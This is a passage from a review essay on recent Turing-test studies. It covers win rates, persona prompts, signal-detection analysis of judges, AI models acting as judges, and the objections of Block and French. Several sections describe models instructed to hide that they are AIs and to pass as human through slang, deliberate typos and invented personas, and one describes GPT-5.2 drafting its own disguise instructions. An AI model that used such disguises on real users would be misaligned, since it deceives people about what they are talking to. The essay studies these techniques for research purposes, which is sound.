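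Experience helped a little more in other studies. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, asked people to judge single written answers rather than conversations, and frequent chatbot users did better in only one of four comparisons. Practice at the game itself may help more. In *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026), schoolchildren who played a live group game got better at finding the AI as the rounds went on. They increasingly asked about things the AI had no way of knowing, so they were learning about that particular opponent rather than about AI in general.

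### Longer games

Five minutes is a short time to question two strangers at once, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 new participants from Prolific and a fixed length of 15 minutes. They replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, with GPT-5. The median conversation now had 22 messages. As in the first experiment, both models passed. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, which was only just significantly above chance, and LLaMa won 56%.

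Among Prolific participants, LLaMa's win rate fell from 65% in the short games to 56% in the longer ones, and ELIZA's fell from 27% to 17%. LLaMa's overall result in the short games was also 56%, but that figure combines students with Prolific participants. Either drop could be due to chance, but together they suggest that extra time helps judges somewhat, though much less than it would if every reply carried a serious risk of exposing the machine. With a 10% risk per reply, for example, going from four replies to eleven would reduce the share of games in which a machine escaped detection from 66% to 31%.

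GPT-5 scored lower than GPT-4.5, which got 76% with Prolific participants. Both the model and the length changed, so we can't say which was responsible for the difference.

### Earlier tests with one witness

Jones, Bergen and two colleagues had previously used the two-party form. With a similar persona, GPT-4 passed as human in 54% of conversations and GPT-4o in 77%. In this form, a model's score is more naturally compared with how often judges call real people human than with 50%, though people often describe a score near 50% as a pass. According to Temtsin and colleagues, judges in the GPT-4 experiment called the real people human 67% of the time, so GPT-4 was still less convincing than a person.

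GPT-4o had a persona in the experiment where it scored 77%, but not in the three-party games, where it scored 21%. The persona probably explains some of the difference, but perhaps not all of it, because the form of the test also changed.

A much larger two-party experiment was an online game called Human or Not. Wellyanto and colleagues report that more than 1.5 million people played, in two-minute chats, and identified their partner correctly 68% of the time. When the partner was a machine, they were right only 60% of the time. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the game's makers gave their bots backstories, slang and deliberate imperfections, and how some bots left in the middle of a chat. Di Maio and colleagues put 17 people and 19 language models into three-minute group chats of four, without saying how many of the four were human,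 and people sometimes mistook models for humans.

### The test that GPT-4-Turbo failed

Temtsin and colleagues thought earlier experiments had departed too far from Turing's instructions. They ran 37 three-party games at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand with no time limit, and excluded people from the computer science and philosophy departments because Turing had said judges shouldn't be experts on machines. They also ran 37 games of Turing's original version, in which a man pretends to be a woman, to find out how often judges go wrong when both witnesses are human.

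The judges identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of the 37 games (97%), but were right in 16 of the games between a man and a woman (43%). Turing proposed comparing these two rates, and by that comparison the machine failed by a wide margin.

Temtsin and colleagues believe that the five-minute limit in other experiments stops judges from examining the witnesses properly. Their own judges took 14 minutes on average to decide about the machine, and only four of their 74 games ended within five minutes. But the length of a game didn't predict whether the judge was right, and Jones and Bergen's models later passed in 15-minute games, so time is unlikely to be the main explanation.

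The instructions are a more likely explanation. Temtsin and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to act as a student at the university, but also to "answer in formal language for up to two sentences" and make frequent grammatical errors. Judges expect formal prose from a machine, and few students write that way in a chat. The prompt also told the model to wait before answering, which a language model can't do by itself. Unless the software added a pause, the speed of the replies could have shown judges that they were talking to a machine.

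Temtsin and colleagues also object to the prompt in the GPT-4 experiment, which gave the model a terse persona that made spelling mistakes and didn't take the game very seriously. They suspect that GPT-4 passed because of the persona, which reminds them of Eugene Goostman, the chatbot that posed as a Ukrainian schoolboy. The comparison is fair up to a point, since being a bored teenager excuses short answers just as being a foreign child excuses mistakes. But an excuse isn't enough to pass the test, since some judges took ELIZA's evasions as a sign of an uncooperative human and it still lost more than three-quarters of its games.

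### A test in Finnish

Most of these tests were in English, the language with the most text for models to learn from. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected a model to do worse in Finnish, because there is less Finnish text to learn from and everyday spoken Finnish differs greatly from the written language. In earlier imitation games of the same kind, even second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland found it hard to pass as majority Finns.

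In May 2026, 36 people completed the test with GPT-5.2. Each judge sent a question to a person and to the model, saw both answers together, and guessed which was the person's. After at least three questions, the judge gave a final verdict. Seventeen judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. Segersven and Henttonen had predicted that the model would fail, but it passed. However, with so few judges, the result is compatible with a true accuracy of about 34% to 69%.

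Segersven and Henttonen got the persona prompt from GPT-5.2 itself, by describing the experiment and asking for instructions that would make a language model believable. The model wrote that the aim was "not to appear intelligent or helpful" but to seem like an ordinary person, and recommended unfinished sentences, forgotten details and occasional sarcasm. Jones and Bergen had concluded that models couldn't easily work out how to seem human without guidance, but GPT-5.2 apparently could, at least when asked to think about the problem first.

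Segersven and Henttonen gave the model one advantage. For every question, the software supplied it with the length of the human's answer and an instruction to write a reply of about the same length, so a judge couldn't identify the model by noticing that one witness always wrote more.

The study didn't include a weak program like ELIZA, so the final verdicts alone can't rule out that the judges were guessing, but their explanations can. In 23 cases, a judge cited colloquial Finnish as a reason to think an answer was human. The judge was right in two of these cases, wrong in 15 and undecided in six. Someone flipping a coin would get two or fewer of the 17 decided cases right only about once in 850 attempts. In one case, the model's answer had a missing comma and a casual spelling of a verb, and the judge picked it as the human one over an answer that recommended buying Bitcoin at 18.

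Judges who looked for signs of a personal life, such as memories and tastes, did slightly better than chance, and those who probed for the technical limits of language models may have too. Language was the worst guide, yet half the judges tried it first, using a rule that works on human impostors. In earlier games where people imitated other people, language had been the best guide, because outsiders usually get the local way of speaking slightly wrong.

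### Reading a conversation and taking part in one

The largest study of this kind, *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, October 2026), reports 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges. The tests cover six tasks, including describing pictures, associating words and naming the main colour in an image. They include relatively little live conversation. In most of the tasks, judges saw a finished answer and said whether a person or a machine had produced it.

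The 2025 preprint *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* reports that judges who read finished conversations recognised human contributions as human 66% of the time, but machine contributions as machine only 47% of the time. When Blenderbot, an older chatbot, talked with other machines, judges called it human 67% of the time, slightly more often than they did for people talking to each other.

Zhang and colleagues then ran a live three-party test with GPT-3.5-Turbo, and the judges were right every time. The judges could now choose the questions, and the model sometimes refused to answer on the grounds that it was an AI. Its replies also differed from the human's in length and timing, even though the software was designed to disguise this. The judges still made no mistakes when Zhang and colleagues asked the human witnesses to imitate a machine. In a further 188 trials with the newer Llama-3-70B,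 with its safeguards switched off, the judges did make some mistakes, but they became more accurate as the conversations grew longer.

Judges evidently did much better against GPT-3.5-Turbo when they could ask questions, so it is risky to treat the study's tens of thousands of judgements about finished answers as Turing tests. Zhang and colleagues call the judgements "Turing-like" for this reason, and say they aren't trying to measure intelligence.

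In the same study, Zhang and colleagues gave the language tasks to 33 AI experts, who were better than other people at recognising machine-written answers but no better at recognising human ones. Professional expertise may therefore help where casual use doesn't, but none of these studies tested experts against a model with a good persona in live conversation.

It is still much harder for a machine to pass as human in speech than in text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), judges considered the best speaking system human in 38% of cases, compared with 87% for real speakers of English and 70% for real speakers of Chinese. Turing excluded voices from his game so that they wouldn't count against the machine.

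### What separates the passes from the failures

Wellyanto and colleagues ran a more personal version of the test, in which Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro used ten years of one man's messages to imitate him. His friends and colleagues talked to both the man and the model and had to pick the man. They were right in 13 of 20 rounds, which could be luck but also fits judges who can tell the difference about two-thirds of the time. The table compares this result with those of the other live three-party tests.

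| Test | Model | Character | Length | Judges wrongly chose the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen, short games | GPT-4.5 | Slangy young introvert | Up to 5 minutes | 73% |
| Jones and Bergen, long games | GPT-5 | Slangy young introvert | 15 minutes | 59% |
| Segersven and Henttonen | GPT-5.2 | Casual young Finn | 30 to 100 minutes | 44% |
| Wellyanto and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Pro | A man the judge knows | About 10 minutes | 35% |
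| Temtsin and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Student writing formally | 14 minutes on average | 3% |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Invented personal profile | 1 to 20 exchanges | 0% |

The length of a game is a poor measure of how much evidence a judge gets. The Finnish games were the longest, but everyone played judge and witness at once, and the typical judge asked only about five questions. A judge in Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games saw more of each witness.

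The tests differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show which difference mattered. Comparisons within a single experiment are more informative. When Jones and Bergen changed only the character, keeping the model and the kind of judge the same, GPT-4.5's win rate doubled. No other factor has such clear evidence behind it. Win rates for the same model also differed by up to 21 points between their two groups of judges, but the groups received slightly different prompts and talked to different human witnesses.

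The choice of model matters too. GPT-3.5-Turbo revealed that it was an AI. But a more capable model doesn't automatically seem more human. GPT-4.5 without a persona did about as badly as ELIZA, because being knowledgeable, clear and helpful doesn't help a model pass the test. GPT-5.2 is the newest model in these tests, and developers have since released stronger ones. Their scores would probably depend less on their knowledge than on how well they can predict what a judge expects a person to sound like.

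## Separating the judge's error from the machine's likeness to people

A machine can pass the Turing test because it writes like a person, or because the judge fails to notice that it doesn't. The score is the same either way. To find out how much the judge's error contributed to a pass, we have to separate the judge's tendency to answer "human" from their ability to tell humans and machines apart, and then check whether the text contained clues that a better judge could have used.

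### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory describes decisions based on uncertain evidence, such as whether a shadow on an X-ray is a tumour. Doctors differ in how well they can tell tumours from harmless shadows, which the theory calls sensitivity. They also differ in how suspicious a shadow has to look before they order a biopsy, which it calls the criterion. A doctor who orders a biopsy for everyone never misses a tumour, but may be very poor at telling tumours from harmless shadows.

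Suppose the judge in a two-party Turing test gives each witness a score for how human they seem. The scores for people and for the machine each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and they average 1 for people and 0 for the machine. The judge's sensitivity is the distance between these averages in standard deviations, which here is 1. The judge says "human" whenever the score is above some threshold.

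| Judge says "human" above | Calls people human | Calls the machine human | Right overall, with equal numbers of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 69% |
| −0.5 | 93% | 69% | 62% |
| 1.5 | 31% | 7% | 62% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to −0.5 more than doubles the machine's pass rate, although neither the machine nor the judge's ability to recognise it has changed. Real people's scores also rise, which shows that the judge has become more lenient. Someone who saw only the machine's score would think the machine had become far more lifelike. The judge with a threshold of 1.5 is like Turing's wary jurors, and mistakes most of the people for machines.

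We can recover the sensitivity from the verdicts with a short formula:

sensitivity = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*H* is the share of people the judge calls human, *F* is the share of machines the judge calls human, and *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve. For example, 50% becomes 0, 69% becomes 0.5 and 93% becomes 1.5. Subtracting *z*(*F*) from *z*(*H*) gives 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1 for the judge with a threshold of 0.5 and 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 for the judge with a threshold of −0.5.

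### Why a second witness helps

In the three-party form, the judge doesn't need a threshold, because they pick whichever witness seems more human. With the same bell curves, the person's lead over the machine averages 1, with a standard deviation of √2, so the machine wins 24% of games with any of the three judges. Extra trust that adds a point to every impression doesn't change the judge's choice.

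The extra trust cancels out only if both witnesses benefit equally. A charitable judge may help the machine more, because a vague reply gains more from a generous reading than a clear one does. A judge might also be so trusting that both witnesses seem completely human, and then have to guess. In both cases the judge's generosity shrinks the difference between the witnesses, which could push a weak machine's win rate up towards 50%. This may have contributed to LLaMa's 56%, but it can't easily explain why judges would prefer a machine to real people by a wide margin.

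Under the bell-curve assumption, GPT-4.5's 73% win rate with a persona in Jones and Bergen's short games means that its average impression was √2 × *z*(73%), or about 0.87 spreads, above its human opponents'. Its 36% win rate without the persona puts it about 0.5 below them. A few lines of instructions apparently made it seem more human to judges by nearly one and a half spreads. ELIZA's 23% win rate puts it about 1 below people, much like the machine in the worked example.

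This fits Jones and Bergen's suggestion that GPT-4.5 matched judges' idea of a person better than real people did. Judges who think minds are rare could mistake the model for a person as easily as judges who see minds everywhere, if both had the same wrong idea of how people and machines differ.

### How much trust adds to two-party scores

Players of the online game Human or Not were mildly inclined to trust that their partner was human. They mistook 40% of the machines for people and, according to Jones and Bergen's *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), recognised 73% of the people, which gives a sensitivity of about 0.87. With the same sensitivity and no lean either way, they would have passed about 33% of the machines, so their trust raised the machines' pass rate by about seven percentage points. In a three-party game, the machines would probably have won about 27% of the time.

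This bias can be far larger, and AI judges can have it too. For *Judging the Judges*, Rathi, Bergen and Jones (2025) collected 616 two-party conversations of up to five minutes from 111 students. Another 50 students each read and judged 50 of the transcripts. The language model GPT-4o then judged the same set. The sensitivities in the table are calculated with the formula above.

| Judge | Recognised people | Recognised machines | Right overall | Sensitivity |
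|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students in the conversation | 71% | 60% | 64% | 0.8 |
| Students reading transcripts | 73% | 53% | 60% | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o reading transcripts | 92% | 25% | 49% | 0.7 |

Judging by Rathi and colleagues' figures, GPT-4o could tell humans from machines about as well as the students who read the same transcripts, although the researchers conclude that it is less sensitive to the difference than people are. It answered "human" 81% of the time, even though nearly two-thirds of the witnesses were machines. With the same sensitivity and no bias towards either answer, it would have been right about 64% of the time. These estimates are rough because they combine ten different machine witnesses. GPT-4o identified ELIZA as a machine 84% of the time, but it identified its own most successful persona, which wrote informally and made spelling mistakes, only 5% of the time.

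The students who read transcripts called that persona human 84% of the time, against 73% for real people. A good part of the 84% comes from the readers' general willingness to say "human", which also raised the figure for real people. The machine's lead over people is only about 0.4 standard deviations, which would give it a win rate of roughly 61% in a three-party game. That lead is real, and would remain if the readers had a stricter threshold for saying "human".

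The students who asked the questions did only slightly better than those who read the answers, and the difference could be chance. In an earlier experiment by the same group, *GPT-4 is Judged More Human than Humans* (2025), readers did about 16 points worse than live judges. But those readers came from a different population, so they may have known less about how the witnesses talked. Choosing their own questions seems to have helped the students little, either because they didn't know which questions would expose a machine or because GPT-4o could answer the ones they thought of.

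A reader and a live judge reached the same verdict on a conversation 68% of the time. Live judges also saw how long each reply took, which may explain some of the disagreement. Even so, readers and judges came from the same student body and disagreed on about a third of conversations, so a verdict depends a good deal on who gives it.

### Encoding and readout

Sensitivity still depends on both the judge and the machine. A low figure could mean that the machine writes just like a person, or that it writes differently and the judge misses the difference. Zhao and colleagues distinguish the encoding, which is the information in a text about who wrote it, from the readout, which is the judge's use of that information. If the text contains no such information, no judge could do better than chance. If the information is there but the judge doesn't extract it, a better judge might succeed, so the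 pass is better evidence about the judge than about the machine.

To measure the judge's error separately from the machine's likeness to people, the researchers used written answers to the Strange Stories test, in which people read a short story about, for example, a lie, a joke or a misunderstanding and explain what a character meant. They kept only correct answers, so that nobody could identify the machine by its failure to understand the story. Each judge read one story with two answers, one from a person and one from a GPT model. Half the judges had to find the human's answer and half had to find the AI's. About half of the 3,824 participants judged answers from GPT-4, and the rest judged answers from the newer GPT-5. GPT-4 and GPT-5 also each judged answers from their own generation.

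For the encoding, Zhao and colleagues described each answer by 12 features, including length, punctuation, typing errors and unnecessary repetition. They fitted a simple statistical model that adds up the weighted differences between two answers' features to predict which answer a human wrote. It was right for 98.3% of the pairs with GPT-4 and 92.5% of the pairs with GPT-5. GPT-5 wrote more like people than GPT-4 did, but its answers were still easy to distinguish from human answers.

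People made much less use of this information:

| Who wrote the AI answers | Judge | Sensitivity when finding the human | Sensitivity when finding the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | People | 1.10 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | −1.11 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5 | People | 0.27 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 2.01 | 2.09 |

These numbers aren't on the same scale as those in the worked example. Researchers usually divide by √2 when judges choose between two options, but Zhao and colleagues didn't. They also calculated sensitivity separately for each pair of answers from a handful of judgements, with a correction that stops even a perfect judge from scoring above about 2.6, so GPT-5's scores are close to the maximum. The criterion here measures a preference for the first or second answer, because a judge who must choose one of two answers can't call both human. GPT-4 strongly preferred the first answer, while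 people judging GPT-4's answers had no preference for either position.

Finding the human and finding the AI are logically the same task, because identifying one answer identifies the other. But with GPT-5's answers, people did considerably better when they looked for the AI. The texts were identical in both tasks, so the difference must come from how people read them. Judges in the three-party Turing test have to pick the human, which was the harder task for the people in this comparison.

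GPT-4's score of −1.11 means it usually picked the wrong answer. A judge with no information would score about zero, so GPT-4 could tell the answers apart but mislabeled them. Zhao and colleagues found that it treated longer answers as AI-written when looking for the AI and as human when looking for the human, so it seems to have favored the longer answer in both cases. Jones and Bergen's judges also had a negative sensitivity when they preferred GPT-4.5 to people, but for a different reason.

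The comparison between people and the statistical model isn't quite fair. The model was fitted to pairs with correct labels, while each person judged one pair without practice or feedback. GPT-5 also hadn't been told to imitate a person, and an instruction to make typing errors would have hidden one of the clearest signs that its answers came from a machine. The experiment shows that people missed a lot of usable information in these short written answers. We need other evidence to know whether the same is true of conversations with a machine told to pass as human.

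### Outdated clues

Zhao and colleagues worked out from the judges' choices how much weight they had given each feature, then compared these weights with the ones that actually identified the author. They scored the match from −1, for a judge who uses all the right features backwards, to 1, for a judge who weighs everything correctly. With GPT-4's answers, people scored 0.70 when finding the human and 0.78 when finding the AI. With GPT-5's answers, the scores fell to 0.35 and 0.62. GPT-5 as a judge scored about 0.92 in both tasks.

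Length explains much of the fall. GPT-4's answers were much longer than people's, so guessing that the longer answer was the machine's was a good rule. GPT-5's answers were about as long as people's, and the best clues were now its denser punctuation and lack of typing errors. Judges made little use of these clues and still gave considerable weight to length. Zhao and colleagues suggest that their judges were applying a rule that had worked on an earlier generation of models.

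The judges' experience with chatbots partly supports this explanation. People who used chatbots at least a few times a week ignored length when identifying the AI and correctly relied on punctuation and typing errors. But they were no better than others at identifying the human, so experience evidently didn't give them a rule for both questions. Because the study didn't assign anyone to use chatbots more, frequent users may also differ from other people in age or education.

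A clue that no longer works in one setting may still work in another. In the group chats run by Di Maio and colleagues, the machines' messages were on average more than three times as long as people's, so anyone suspicious of long messages would have had some success. But concise machine messages were often as short as human ones. A judge can't rely on a fixed list of signs, because the signs depend on the model, its instructions and what the witnesses are writing.

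Relying on an outdated clue is a different error from attributing minds too readily. An over-trusting judge can improve by demanding more evidence before answering "human", or by comparing the machine with a person. Neither change helps a judge who still believes that machines write long, formal messages, because that judge would misinterpret the evidence. That judge needs up-to-date information or practice with feedback.

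Judges' explanations don't reliably show which clues they use. Zhao and colleagues asked every judge to explain their choice, then compared the features mentioned with the ones that predicted the choices. They call a judge's knowledge of its own method meta-readout. People judging GPT-4's answers described their method fairly well, with a match of about 0.63 on the same scale from −1 to 1. But when people looked for GPT-5's answers, the features they named overlapped with the ones they used no more than a random selection would have.

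GPT-5 was worse than people at explaining its choices, with a match of about 0.30, although its choices were excellent. It reported treating detail and an analytical tone as signs of AI, but when choosing, it treated both as signs of a human. Each person made only one choice, so these results describe groups, but they are a reason to be cautious about the explanations judges gave in live Turing tests. A judge who attributes a verdict to a typing error may have been influenced by something else.

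### What was left in the conversations

Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Turing Bench*, reused 557 of Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. They gave various programs the two transcripts from each game and asked which conversation had a human witness. The original judges had been right in 55% of these games. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 78%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 76%, and GPTZero, a commercial program for detecting AI-written text, in 89%.

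The persona made an enormous difference to every judge that reads for meaning:

| Judge | Right when the machine had no persona | Right when it had the persona |
|---|---|---|
| Original human judges | 69% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96% | 59% |

GPTZero did about as well with the persona as without it. The persona therefore changed what people noticed but left plenty of information in the text about who had written it. The passes in these games were what Zhao and colleagues call failures of readout.

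A wrong verdict isn't always the judge's fault, even when a detector such as GPTZero gets it right. GPTZero looks for statistical patterns, such as how predictable each word is to a language model, which no human judge can calculate during a chat. Similarly, we wouldn't say that art experts had a poor eye because they missed a forgery that only a chemical analysis of the paint could reveal. A faint statistical pattern in someone's choice of words seems as irrelevant to intelligence as the voices and looks that Turing excluded from his test.

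We can fairly blame the judges for doing worse than chance in the persona games. But Claude's 59% suggests that a reader without GPTZero's statistics can do only slightly better than chance on the same conversations. With the persona, the machines really had become hard to tell from people by any ordinary reading.

Hager and colleagues trained a small language model on labelled conversations from the games, and it classified 78% of others correctly. A program that only counted words got 47%, no better than guessing, so the useful patterns must lie in how the witnesses combined words. Human judges might learn some of these patterns with practice if they were told after each game whether they had been right, but Jones and Bergen didn't tell them.

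GPTZero also has a weakness that people don't share. It was right in only 59% of the games with ELIZA, because ELIZA's stock replies lack the statistical patterns of a language model. Claude and GPT-5.5 recognised ELIZA every time. Hager and colleagues conclude that GPTZero detects language models rather than machines in general. A judge who relied on it would have a very good clue, but one that could go out of date.

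### Why AI judges succeed in some tests and fail in others

*When machines judge humanness*, a study published in October 2026, seems to contradict these results. Seven language models, including GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, each questioned one hidden participant at a time, asking up to ten questions before deciding whether it was a human or an AI. The models identified only three AI participants in 98 tests, according to *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026). On average, they rated the AIs 88% likely to be human and the people 78% likely.

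In the two-party test, the judge models could call everyone human, and they nearly did. That explains why they caught so few AIs, but not why they rated AIs higher than people. A stricter judge with the same impressions would have rejected more of the people than of the AIs. The judge models therefore had both a strong bias towards answering "human" and a mistaken picture of what humans are like.

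The judges asked most often about emotions, memories and behaviour, and most often justified their verdicts by how authentic a participant's personality or emotions seemed. Language models can describe a childhood memory fluently, while a person answering the tenth question from a computer may make little effort. Müller's *KI scheitert am umgekehrten Turing-Test* (2026) reports that the 20 human participants were members of the research group, so they may not have answered as strangers would. It also reports that the judges caught 6.1% of the AIs that had minimal instructions to seem human, and none of those with a detailed prompt asking for a consistent personality, short and varied answers and occasional mistakes.

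The direction of bias varies between AI judges. In the speech experiments of *Human or Machine?*, nine AI models judged recorded dialogues and were right 45% of the time on average, while people were right 73% of the time. The models' average hides different kinds of error. Several models called most dialogues human, one called most of them machine-made, and another answered almost at random.

Forcing a judge to choose between two texts removes any general lean toward one verdict, which is partly why GPT-5 did so well in Zhao and colleagues' study and Claude Opus 4.6 in Hager and colleagues'. But a forced choice doesn't guarantee accuracy. GPT-4 also had to choose between two answers and often chose wrongly. On Hager and colleagues' transcripts, GPT-4 was right 48% of the time and GPT-3.5 only 40%. A judge also needs a roughly correct idea of how machines write, and newer models generally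 have a better one. There are exceptions, such as the fairly recent Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored 45% to 47% on the transcripts.

Machines are also harder to detect when they are disguised as people. GPT-5 had to identify answers by a model that hadn't tried to seem human, and Claude lost most of its advantage when the witness had a persona. All the AI participants in *When machines judge humanness* were told to hide that they were AIs, so their judges faced the harder version of the task.

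Familiarity with a model's writing may also help a judge. GPT-5 judged its own answers, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 came out later than the models they judged, so their training data may have included text by those models. But familiarity can't be enough by itself, since the judges in *When machines judge humanness* questioned the same set of models and still missed nearly all of them.

Another difference between the experiments is that the AI judges that did well read finished texts, while the seven that did badly had to think up their own questions. Nobody has tested the effect of this difference separately. Recognising a machine's writing and knowing what to ask it may be different skills, and a Turing test judge needs both. An experiment could separate them by letting Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.5 question a person and a machine with a persona, then having another copy of the same model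 judge the transcripts.

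## What a pass is evidence for

Even a judge who never made a mistake would tell us only which witness was human. To treat the Turing test as a measure of general intelligence, we also have to infer that if judges take a machine for a person, it can achieve many kinds of goals and solve new problems. The experiments give us a reason to be wary of that inference.

### Seeming human

GPT-4.5's win rate in Jones and Bergen's short games rose from 36% to 73% when it received the persona prompt. The prompt didn't teach GPT-4.5 any mathematics or make it better at planning a journey, so the increase didn't come from greater general intelligence. GPT-4o without a persona won 21% of its games, and ELIZA won 23%. Anyone who knew only these win rates would think the two equally capable, although GPT-4o can write a working program or summarise a contract and ELIZA can only rephrase the user's words.

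The persona brought out GPT-4.5's ability to play a young introvert. A defender of the test might say that the model already had this ability. That's fair, and it's a reason to judge a machine by its best performance rather than its worst, but it doesn't make the pass evidence of a more general ability.

Jones and Bergen suggest that the Turing test is a test of humanlikeness rather than a direct test of intelligence. It measures humanlikeness indirectly, by how well a witness fits the judge's idea of people or departs from the judge's idea of AI. In 1950, a machine would probably have given itself away by its lack of intellect, so a test of humanlikeness was in practice also a test of intelligence. Machines have since overtaken most people at chess and arithmetic, and judges now look for a personality or a sense of humour, so passing requires something different under the same rules. Judges'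 expectations will presumably change again, and a machine could then pass one year and fail the next without any change in its abilities.

Segersven and Henttonen think the test shows whether a machine can pass as a member of a particular social world, not whether it is intelligent. In an earlier test among rock climbers, a language model knew the slang and the facts but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. It would be odd to treat that result as a measure of general intelligence, since many brilliant people would also fail to pass as climbers. Segersven and Henttonen also warn against dismissing a pass as surface mimicry, because people usually need long experience of a community before they can talk like its members.

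Jones and Bergen also argue that no machine can pass through superficial tricks alone, though a capable one can fail for superficial reasons. Each three-party game compares the machine with a real person, so to pass, the machine has to seem more human than its opponent about half the time. ELIZA relied on tricks and usually lost, which supports their argument. A pass by a language model does show that it can follow a short conversation wherever the judge takes it, which earlier chatbots couldn't do. How much else it shows depends on what judges choose to test, and they tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of the short games.

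### Block's lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), thought that human judges might reject an intelligent machine because its style was "machinish", or accept a mindless one because people are gullible. But his main argument didn't depend on such mistakes. He argued that even if we could define a sensible reply without relying on anyone's opinion, a machine could be capable of replying sensibly to anything and still have no intelligence.

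Block's machine stores every hour-long typed conversation in which the machine's side makes sense. The number of these is finite, because English has a finite number of words and a person can type only so much in an hour. An enormous team of programmers lists them all, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types an opening line, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second line. After the judge's next line, it finds the conversations that begin with those three lines, picks one and types the fourth. It can go on like this for an hour without saying anything silly, but all it does is search a list. Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", and that any wit in its replies belongs to the programmers.

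He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once, white against one and black against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves in the other game. The man is certain to beat one of them or draw with both, however little he understands chess.

The obvious objection to Block's machine is that nobody could build it. Block starts from an estimate that English has 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, arbitrarily supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allows 100 sentences for an hour's conversation. That gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a calculation by McDermott that a table for 50 exchanges would need about 10²²²⁷⁸ entries. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) proposes to rate systems, roughly, by the range of what they can handle relative to their size, so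 a giant table scores almost nothing however convincing its replies are.

Block answers that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence and one imaginable exception can refute a definition. Some people would rather amend the definition to require that an intelligent system also avoid this explosive growth in the number of possibilities it searches. Block replies that they have then conceded his point, because they are judging the machine partly by how it produces its replies.

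Block's table counts against the test as a definition of intelligence, but it hardly weakens the test as evidence. Freire and colleagues point out that Turing didn't claim that being indistinguishable from a human logically guarantees thought, and the Stanford entry takes him to mean that passing makes intelligence more probable. If Block's table can't exist in our universe, its logical possibility is no reason to doubt a machine that does exist. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the linguistic behaviour of Block's machine, rather than its inner workings, shows it to be unintelligent.

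Language models can't be tables of this kind. LLaMa-3.1-405B contains 405 billion adjustable numbers, and even if each could store a whole conversation, they would cover almost none of Block's 10¹⁵⁰⁰. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and so has no entry for 13 × 12. A system that keeps answering new questions correctly must be doing more than looking up stored answers.

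However, Block also describes a simpler machine, with a modest table and some of ELIZA's tricks, designed only to do as well as an ordinary, easily bored person. He suggests that if the table is out of date, the programmers could imitate a Robinson Crusoe who has heard no news for 25 years.

Jones and Bergen's games were short enough to suit a machine like this, since a witness typically sent only about four replies. If judges chose from 1,000 likely remarks at each turn, a table for the whole game would need about a trillion entries, which would fit on a few hard drives. If they chose freely from Block's 10¹⁵ sentences, it would need 10⁶⁰ entries. The table is therefore too large to build only if judges say unexpected things, and in most of these games they made small talk.

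Damassino (2019), in *The Questioning Turing Test*, tries to rule out both ELIZA's evasions and Block's table by making the machine ask the questions. The machine must use the judge's answers to find something out, and Damassino scores it separately for seeming human, reaching the right answer and needing few questions. Evasion doesn't help the machine here, but a table might still handle a simple version, such as one with 20 yes-or-no questions, which has only about a million possible sequences of answers.

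John Searle made a different objection in 1980, that following a program isn't enough for understanding. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and answering questions in Chinese by following written rules, so well that people outside think he is fluent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises his position as saying that no amount of successful behaviour could settle whether a machine understands. But general intelligence is an ability to achieve goals and solve problems. If the room can diagnose diseases and design bridges, it has a good deal of that ability, whether or not anything inside understands Chinese.

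### French's seagulls

In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, the psychologist Robert French (1990) made nearly the opposite complaint to Block's. He agreed with Turing that anything able to pass would be intelligent, but thought the test was much too hard, for reasons that had little to do with intelligence in general.

French imagines an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there can't agree on a definition of flight, so they decide to certify a machine as able to fly if they can't tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Bullets and soap bubbles fail, as they should, but so do helicopters, jet planes and bats. The philosophers have invented a test for flying like a seagull, and French thinks Turing's test is likewise a test for thinking like a human. He also objects that the Turing test gives only a yes or no, whereas a good test of intelligence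 should reflect the differences between a spider, a sparrow and a dog.

GPT-4.5 was in the same position as the helicopter when it played without a persona and usually lost. This doesn't refute Turing, who never claimed that a machine that fails has no intelligence. But a test of general intelligence also has to work on minds unlike ours.

French also argued that no computer could pass without having experienced the world as we do, because judges could ask what he calls subcognitive questions, which depend on unconscious associations formed over a lifetime. For example, a judge could ask for ratings of "Flugly" as a name for a child's teddy bear or a glamorous film star, of dry leaves as a hiding place, or of a grand piano as a wheelbarrow. The judge could put these questions to a sample of people beforehand, then see which witness's ratings were closer to theirs.

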